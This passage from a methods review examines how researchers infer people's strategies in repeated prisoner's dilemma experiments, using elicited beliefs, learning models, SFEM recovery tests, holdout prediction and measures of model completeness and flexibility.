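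Talking with a teammate could also change the rule a participant uses. Experiments with three other tasks, including an auction, found no systematic sign that communication changed what individuals suggested. This supports using discussions to study how individuals reason, but Cason and Mui's comparison of groups with individuals suggests that a team's final decision may still differ from what its members would choose alone.

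### Asking what people expect

Many strategies make sense only if a player has certain expectations about the partner. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, measured these expectations in the prisoner's dilemma with 302 participants. Some played supergames of exactly eight rounds, and the others played supergames that continued after each round with probability 7/8, which also last eight rounds on average. Each player earned 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22.

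Participants played four supergames before the researchers mentioned expectations. From then on, they made their own choice in each round and then, before seeing their partner's, stated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought it was that the partner had cooperated. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning 50 extra points, and the scheme made it best to answer honestly whatever their attitude to risk.

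About 80% of participants cooperated in the first round of both the eight-round game and the game with a random end. But after seven rounds of mutual cooperation, participants in the eight-round game gave their partner less than a 60% chance of cooperating again, compared with more than 95% in the random-end game. Someone who expected the partner to repeat the last move would have given the same answer in both games.

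On average, participants' expectations were within two percentage points of actual cooperation rates, but they made systematic errors in particular rounds. In the game with a random end, they underestimated first-round cooperation by 11 points. In the eight-round game, they overestimated cooperation in round 7 by 9.5 points.

### From expected moves to expected strategies

Aoyagi and colleagues also used these answers to infer which strategies people thought others were using. In their example, a player believes the partner uses Always Defect, Always Cooperate or Grim, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the partner will cooperate in the first round. Only Always Defect starts by defecting, so the player must assign it a 40% chance and the other two a combined 60%.

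Suppose the player then defects and the partner cooperates, so the partner can't be playing Always Defect. In round 2, Always Cooperate would cooperate again and Grim would punish. If the player now puts a 10% chance on cooperation, Always Cooperate must account for 10% of the 60% originally placed on these two strategies. The player's original beliefs were therefore 40% Always Defect, 6% Always Cooperate and 54% Grim.

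If both players had cooperated in round 1, the player would have expected both remaining strategies to cooperate in round 2, so the answer would have given no information about the strategies' shares. Uneventful games therefore make expectations hard to interpret, just as they do choices. To get enough informative cases, the researchers used SFEM with ten candidate strategies to group participants by the strategy that best fitted their choices, and assumed that everyone in a group had the same beliefs.

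The largest group in the eight-round game played like Grim for six rounds and then defected. On average, its members expected 43% of others to do the same, 39% to start defecting one round later and 18% to play Grim. The table shows what several plans would earn over eight rounds against each of these strategies. The last column averages these earnings, weighted by the group's beliefs.

| Own plan | Against defection from round 7 | Against defection from round 8 | Against Grim | Average |
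|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 336 | 336 | 336 | 336 |
| Grim, then defect from round 6 | 396 | 396 | 396 | 396 |
| Grim, then defect from round 7 | 384 | 408 | 408 | 398 |
| Grim, then defect from round 8 | 367 | 396 | 420 | 388 |

The group's own plan is the best of the four, but it beats defecting one round earlier by only two points, so a small error in the estimated beliefs could reverse the order of those two.

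Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that, for most groups, the strategy people used was optimal or nearly so given their beliefs. Always Defect in the eight-round game seems to be an exception. Its users put a 75% chance on a strategy that cooperates until late in the game unless the partner defects, and the table shows that Always Defect does badly against such strategies. In the game with a random end, people who always defected expected everyone else to do the same, which makes defection the best reply.

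For 80% of participants in the eight-round game, the best reply to their beliefs involved more cooperation than the best reply to what others actually did. Slightly optimistic expectations can therefore explain why cooperation in such games declines slowly as people gain experience. Correct expectations do not guarantee a good response, however. The researchers cite an experiment by Duffy and colleagues in which participants knew that a computer opponent would play Grim and still often failed to choose the best reply.

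Participants stated their expectations after choosing, so they might have adjusted them to justify their choices. On average, they overestimated how many others used their own strategy, though not in the largest groups. But those who defected in the first round of the eight-round game expected about as much cooperation as those who cooperated, which would be surprising if they were justifying their choices.

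Asking people about their expectations could also have changed how they played. Cooperation in the eight-round game was similar to cooperation in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs but no such questions. Within the new experiment, first-round cooperation did not change significantly when the questions began, after controlling for other influences. This is reasonably good evidence that the questions had little effect on overall cooperation, but they could still have changed the rules people followed after rare histories.

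### Learning from rewards or learning about the opponent

Players who repeat rewarding choices can behave like players who predict their opponent if the most tempting choice is also a good one. *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, by Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, separates these two ways of learning with a competitive game in which each player has two choices. In equilibrium, each player randomises in a way that makes the opponent indifferent between their two choices, so the best mix depends on the opponent's payoffs. The researchers could therefore place player 1's highest payoff on the choice player 1 should make more often, and player 2's on the choice player 2 should make less often. Both would earn the same in equilibrium, but a player 2 who learns from rewards will pick the tempting choice too often and become easy to exploit.

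The researchers first simulated three kinds of learners. The simplest favored choices that had earned high payoffs. Another tracked how often the opponent made each choice, and the most sophisticated also anticipated how its own moves would influence the opponent. When both players learned the same way, player 1 consistently earned more. Player 2 earned more only when it used a much more sophisticated method than player 1.

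The results with people were similar. Only 15% of those in player 2's role earned more than their opponent. They made the tempting choice too often, 48% of the time in the first block of rounds and 45% in the second. Even so, the most sophisticated model was the best fit for most participants, and the model that learned only from rewards was the best fit for fewer than 10%. People in player 2's role whose choices looked more strategic stayed closer to the equilibrium and lost by less, although they did not earn significantly more in total.

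The researchers calculated both strategic learning and equilibrium play from the same choices, so the link between them is weaker evidence than it appears. A measure based on stated expectations or eye movements would provide a more independent test. How strategically people learned in this game was also not directly related to how well they reasoned in games they played only once, so a test of one ability cannot replace a test of the other.

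This design asks participants no questions, so it does not interrupt their thinking. A change of opponent could still affect them, so the researchers had other participants play against computers that used known learning methods. The mix of learning types was similar to that in games between people, with a slight and uncertain tendency towards more strategic learning.

By contrast, the minority-game teams' discussions fitted learning from rewards better, possibly because each team faced two opponents at once. With a single opponent, a player can attribute every result to that person's moves and adjust to them, but with several it is harder to know whose behavior to predict.

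## Checking an inferred rule against behaviour

A rule inferred from choices, discussions or eye movements is a hypothesis about what people will do. Researchers can put it through several tests, some much easier to pass than others. The easiest is whether the rule fits the choices it came from.

### Fit to the same choices

A person facing the opponent who plays C, C, D, C, D, C can respond with 64 different sequences of six choices. Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift produce four of them, so these rules would perfectly explain about 6% of people who chose at random. If the analyst allows one mistake, the four rules cover 20 sequences, or 31%. The more of the possible sequences a set of rules can explain, the less support it gains from explaining the real data. Selten proposed in 1991 that economists judge a model by the share of possible data sets it can explain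 perfectly, a measure that *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses.

Wrong rules fit even better when people's choices are regular. Dal Bó and Fréchette counted how often a participant's choices in a supergame of more than one round exactly matched Always Defect, Grim or Tit-for-Tat. They then simulated players who used the strategies Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated for noisy games, where 60% to 67% of players look back more than one round. The simulated players made mistakes as often as the real participants.

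| Continuation probability | R | Real supergames that fit | Simulated supergames that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 92% | 74–77% |
| 9/10 | 32 | 75% | 43–46% |

Three simple rules would therefore fit about three quarters of the short games even if most players used something more complicated. The gap between the two columns is better evidence for the simple rules than the 92% is. None of the simulated experiments produced as good a fit as the real experiment did.

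### Agreement between a plan and later choices

If someone writes a plan before a supergame, their choices are less likely to match it by accident, because nobody can adjust the plan to fit them afterwards. In the second phase of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2019 experiment, participants had a written plan but still made every choice themselves. In a situation where Grim and Tit-for-Tat call for different choices, participants mostly followed their own plans.

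Agreement between a participant's plan and choices is much weaker evidence when the plan has few chances to fail. Of the 246 participants who had only the five questions, 106 faced a continuation probability of 1/2. At that probability, half of all supergames end after one round, so the plan has to match only one choice in each of them. Participants could also revise the plan to suit their habits after the screen showed them a mismatch. It would be useful to check how often a participant's choices match the plan of someone else in the same session. If they matched that plan almost as often as the participant's own, agreement would be little evidence about the individual.

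### Recovering rules that are already known

Researchers can test an inference method by applying it to players whose rules they know. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested SFEM this way, using only the choices that participants made in the second phase, and compared the estimated strategy shares with the plans those participants had written.

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of plans and the second is the estimate. The candidate strategies also included Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, whose estimate was zero in every game. The percentages of plans differ from those in the earlier table of final plans because they cover more supergames and include the menu sessions.

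| Continuation probability | R | Always Defect | Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | Grim | Tit-for-Tat | Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 53 / 72 | 14 / 24 | 6 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| 1/2 | 48 | 25 / 26 | 3 / 5 | 35 / 55 | 19 / 6 | 3 / 7 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 47 / 48 | 10 / 29 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 4 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 12 / 13 | 0 / 1 | 35 / 57 | 30 / 11 | 8 / 18 |
| 9/10 | 32 | 14 / 21 | 5 / 11 | 17 / 18 | 39 / 42 | 2 / 8 |

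SFEM identified the most common strategy in all five games but was much less accurate about how people punish. With R = 48, it overestimated the share of Grim by about 20 percentage points and underestimated that of Tit-for-Tat by 13 to 19. Some of the errors arose because 15% to 24% of the plans matched none of the five strategies in the table, so the method had to assign those people to a strategy on its list. In the first game, many of these other plans defected in every round and differed from Always Defect only in answers that never affected play.

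But unlisted plans cannot explain every discrepancy. Dal Bó and Fréchette repeated the test using only choices by people whose plan was one of the common strategies. With a continuation probability of 3/4 and R = 48, 36% of these plans were Tit-for-Tat, whereas the estimate from choices was 13%. Participants in this game cooperated in 77% of rounds, so their choices rarely showed how they punished defection.

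The estimates also depend on which candidate strategies are included. With the list from the 2011 study, which left out Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, the estimate for Always Defect rose from 72% to 96% in the first game and from 48% to 74% in the third. In the longest game, the estimate for Tit-for-Tat rose from 42% to 52%. A Suspicious Tit-for-Tat player who meets only defectors behaves exactly like someone who always defects. In a long game, the same player eventually copies a partner's cooperation and looks like a Tit-for-Tat player who defected by mistake in the first round.

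Adding strategies that few people used did less harm. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift had an estimated share of zero, and the two-round punisher T2 never got more than 2%. A longer list included six strategies that look back more than one round. Their combined estimated share was 3% to 21% in the four games that had menu sessions, and 3% to 15% of final plans in those sessions were of this kind. Anwar and Georgalos kept their list short because they worried that a long one would fit chance patterns in short games, but Dal Bó and Fréchette's test suggests that leaving out a common strategy is the greater danger.

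SFEM was far more accurate with simulated players. Dal Bó and Fréchette simulated 1,000 experiments for each game, and the average estimates were within half a percentage point of the true shares. But simulated players follow a strategy on the list and make mistakes at random, as the method assumes. The simulations show that the experiments were large enough, while the comparison with written plans also tests whether those assumptions hold for real people.

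Simulations can still reveal weaknesses in a design. In *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023), players decide in turn whether to pay into a shared pot. Simulations of two versions of the game gave estimates that were accurate on average, but the standard deviation for one type of player was 1.5 points in one version and 7 in the other. Researchers therefore need to run the check for each version they use. The simulations in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) also covered many different mixtures of types, which guards against a method that works for only one mixture.

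No method can recover parts of a rule that never affect play. If players make no mistakes, only six of the ten digits in Nay and Gilligan's two-state automata can be identified for Tit-for-Tat or Grim.

### Predicting choices kept out of the fitting

Holdout data are choices that the analyst sets aside while fitting a model and then tries to predict. In tenfold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into ten parts, fits the model to nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until the model has predicted every part. The meaning of the result depends on how the analyst divides the data.

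If the analyst holds out random rounds, the model is still fitted to the same person's choices just before and after them. Accurate predictions then show that the person behaves consistently, which is a fairly low standard. Holding out a person's last few supergames is a better test of whether the rule still applies with a new partner. Holding out all the data from some people tests whether the estimated mixture of rules describes others from the same population.

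People in the same session influence one another, so holding out whole sessions is safer than holding out individual participants. In the first half of their 2011 sessions, Dal Bó and Fréchette's participants cooperated in 37% of first rounds when the continuation probability was 1/2 and the payoff for mutual cooperation was 48. In the opening phase of a later experiment, participants in the same game cooperated in 62%. A model could predict other people in the same session well and still be wrong by 25 percentage points about cooperation in the next experiment.

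Holding out whole games tests whether a model can predict behavior under payoffs it has never seen. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, studied 23,137 choices in 486 one-off games and divided the choices at random. With this division, a table of the most common choice in each game predicts very well, but it would be useless for a new game because it would have no entry for it. They note that holding out whole games is the right test for extrapolation.

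### Comparing a rule with simple predictions

A high success rate at predicting choices may be easy to achieve. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder combined 232,298 choices from 161 sessions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and reported how often people cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. One can use those figures to calculate how often several simple predictions would be right across all rounds after the first.

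| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% |
| The person always defects | 57% |
| The person repeats their own last move | 86% |
| The person copies the partner's last move (Tit-for-Tat) | 87% |
| The person cooperates only after mutual cooperation | 90% |

Tit-for-Tat predicts correctly 87% of the time, but this is weak support for it because predicting that players will repeat their own last move is correct 86% of the time. The two predictions differ only after rounds in which one player cooperated and the other defected, about 20% of rounds. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016) also reports strong inertia in prisoner's dilemma experiments. Because people tend to continue as they began, a forecast of average cooperation depends heavily on predicting the first round correctly.

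### How much of the predictable behavior a model captures

Even the best possible model makes mistakes, because people in the same situation choose differently. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure a model's completeness, its improvement over a simple baseline as a share of the largest possible improvement:

```
completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)
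```

Researchers estimate the lowest possible error with a lookup table that predicts the most common choice in each situation. In one set of games with three choices, random guessing was wrong 66% of the time and the lookup table 41%. A model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason was wrong 49% of the time. Its completeness, the share of the lookup table's improvement over random guessing that it achieves, is (0.66 − 0.49)/(0.66 − 0.41), or 68%. In games where one choice was clearly best against a random opponent, the same model was 97% complete, so the result depends on which games the experimenter runs.

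The baseline matters just as much. The last prediction in the prisoner's dilemma table above picks the more common choice after each outcome of the previous round, so it is the lookup table for anyone who knows only that round. Tit-for-Tat is 92% complete if the baseline is a coin toss, but only about 13% complete if the baseline is repetition. A researcher who wants to show that people respond to their partners should use the 13% figure.

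Completeness also depends on what information the model is allowed to use. A lookup table based on the last three rounds, or on who is choosing, could make fewer errors than one based on the last round alone. But a lookup table needs many observations of each situation. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder did not calculate completeness for average cooperation, because 161 sessions were too few to estimate the lowest possible error.

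### Penalties for flexible models

A model can be highly complete because it describes people well or because it could fit almost anything. The Bayesian information criterion addresses this by penalizing each extra parameter. With n observations, it favours adding a parameter only if doing so makes the data more than √n times as probable. This threshold is 10 times for 100 observations and 100 times for 10,000, so the result can depend on whether the analyst counts people or choices as observations. In the rock, paper, scissors study, all the programs had the same number of parameters, so the criterion could not distinguish the simple ones from the complicated ones, and Wang and colleagues measured the complexity of the code instead.

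*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) proposes measuring a model's restrictiveness by checking how closely it can fit artificial data sets. If it fits most of them, its success with real data is unremarkable. Such flexibility led to false detections of Semi-Grim among Romero and Rosokha's participants, because its free probability could adapt to people who followed quite different rules. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) also suggests scoring a theory on the whole range of predictions it allows, not only the best-fitting one. A theory that allows many poor predictions then gets a lower score.

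### New payoffs and longer games

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested whether a simple learning model with six parameters could predict average cooperation in a session without using any choices from that session. In the model, a player's chance of cooperating in the first round of a supergame depends on the game and on what cooperation and defection earned in earlier supergames. In later rounds, all players follow the same Semi-Grim rule.

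The researchers first held out sessions at random. They then divided the games into five groups by how much their payoffs and length favored cooperation, and predicted each group from the other four. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Method | New sessions | New group of games |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 23 | 30 |
| Straight line based on how favorable the game is to cooperation | 14 | 16 |
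| Best machine-learning algorithm | 12 | 15 |
| Learning model | 12 | 13 |

The machine-learning algorithm does about as well as the learning model in familiar games but loses more accuracy in new ones, a difference that a random split of the data would have hidden. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder cite a similar result from Andrews and colleagues for choices between gambles.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's main experiment suggested that Tit-for-Tat becomes more common relative to Grim as games get longer, and their extra sessions provide a small test of this. In menu sessions with a continuation probability of 0.95, 9 of the 11 people who chose one of these two strategies chose Tit-for-Tat, compared with 8 of 15 at 0.9. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Memory-one strategies made up 75% of plans at 0.95 and 85% at 0.9, partly because more people in the longer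 games chose a version of Grim that punishes only after two defections. A list of rules that works well for short games may therefore need additions for longer ones.

### Why a correct average does not validate individual rules

Average cooperation is 50% in every round if half of a group always cooperates and half always defects, if everyone tosses a coin, or if every Tit-for-Tat player meets a Suspicious Tit-for-Tat player and the two take turns defecting. A model based on any one of these groups would predict the average of the other two perfectly but be wrong about nearly everyone in them. The same problem arose in the minority game, where players who never switched and players who chose at random had the same average score.

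The learning model's success has the same limitation. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder allowed for two types of people with different parameters, the predictions of average cooperation hardly improved, but differences between people can cancel out in the average. The researchers acknowledge that behaviour varies a lot between individuals, and that people who cooperate a third of the time after a one-sided outcome need not be randomising deliberately. Versions of the model in which people learned to choose between fixed strategies predicted averages less well, but they included only two or three strategies, so this is weak evidence about fixed rules in general.

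To test an individual's rule, the experimenter has to predict what that person will do, preferably in situations where rival rules lead to different choices. The experimenter could infer a rule from the first part of a session and then pair the participant with a programmed opponent. Distinguishing Grim from Tit-for-Tat requires an opponent that defects once and then cooperates for several rounds. A correct prediction would be strong evidence for the rule, especially if it held over several such games. A wrong prediction would be harder to interpret, because the participant may have followed the inferred rule with earlier partners and switched to another with the new opponent.
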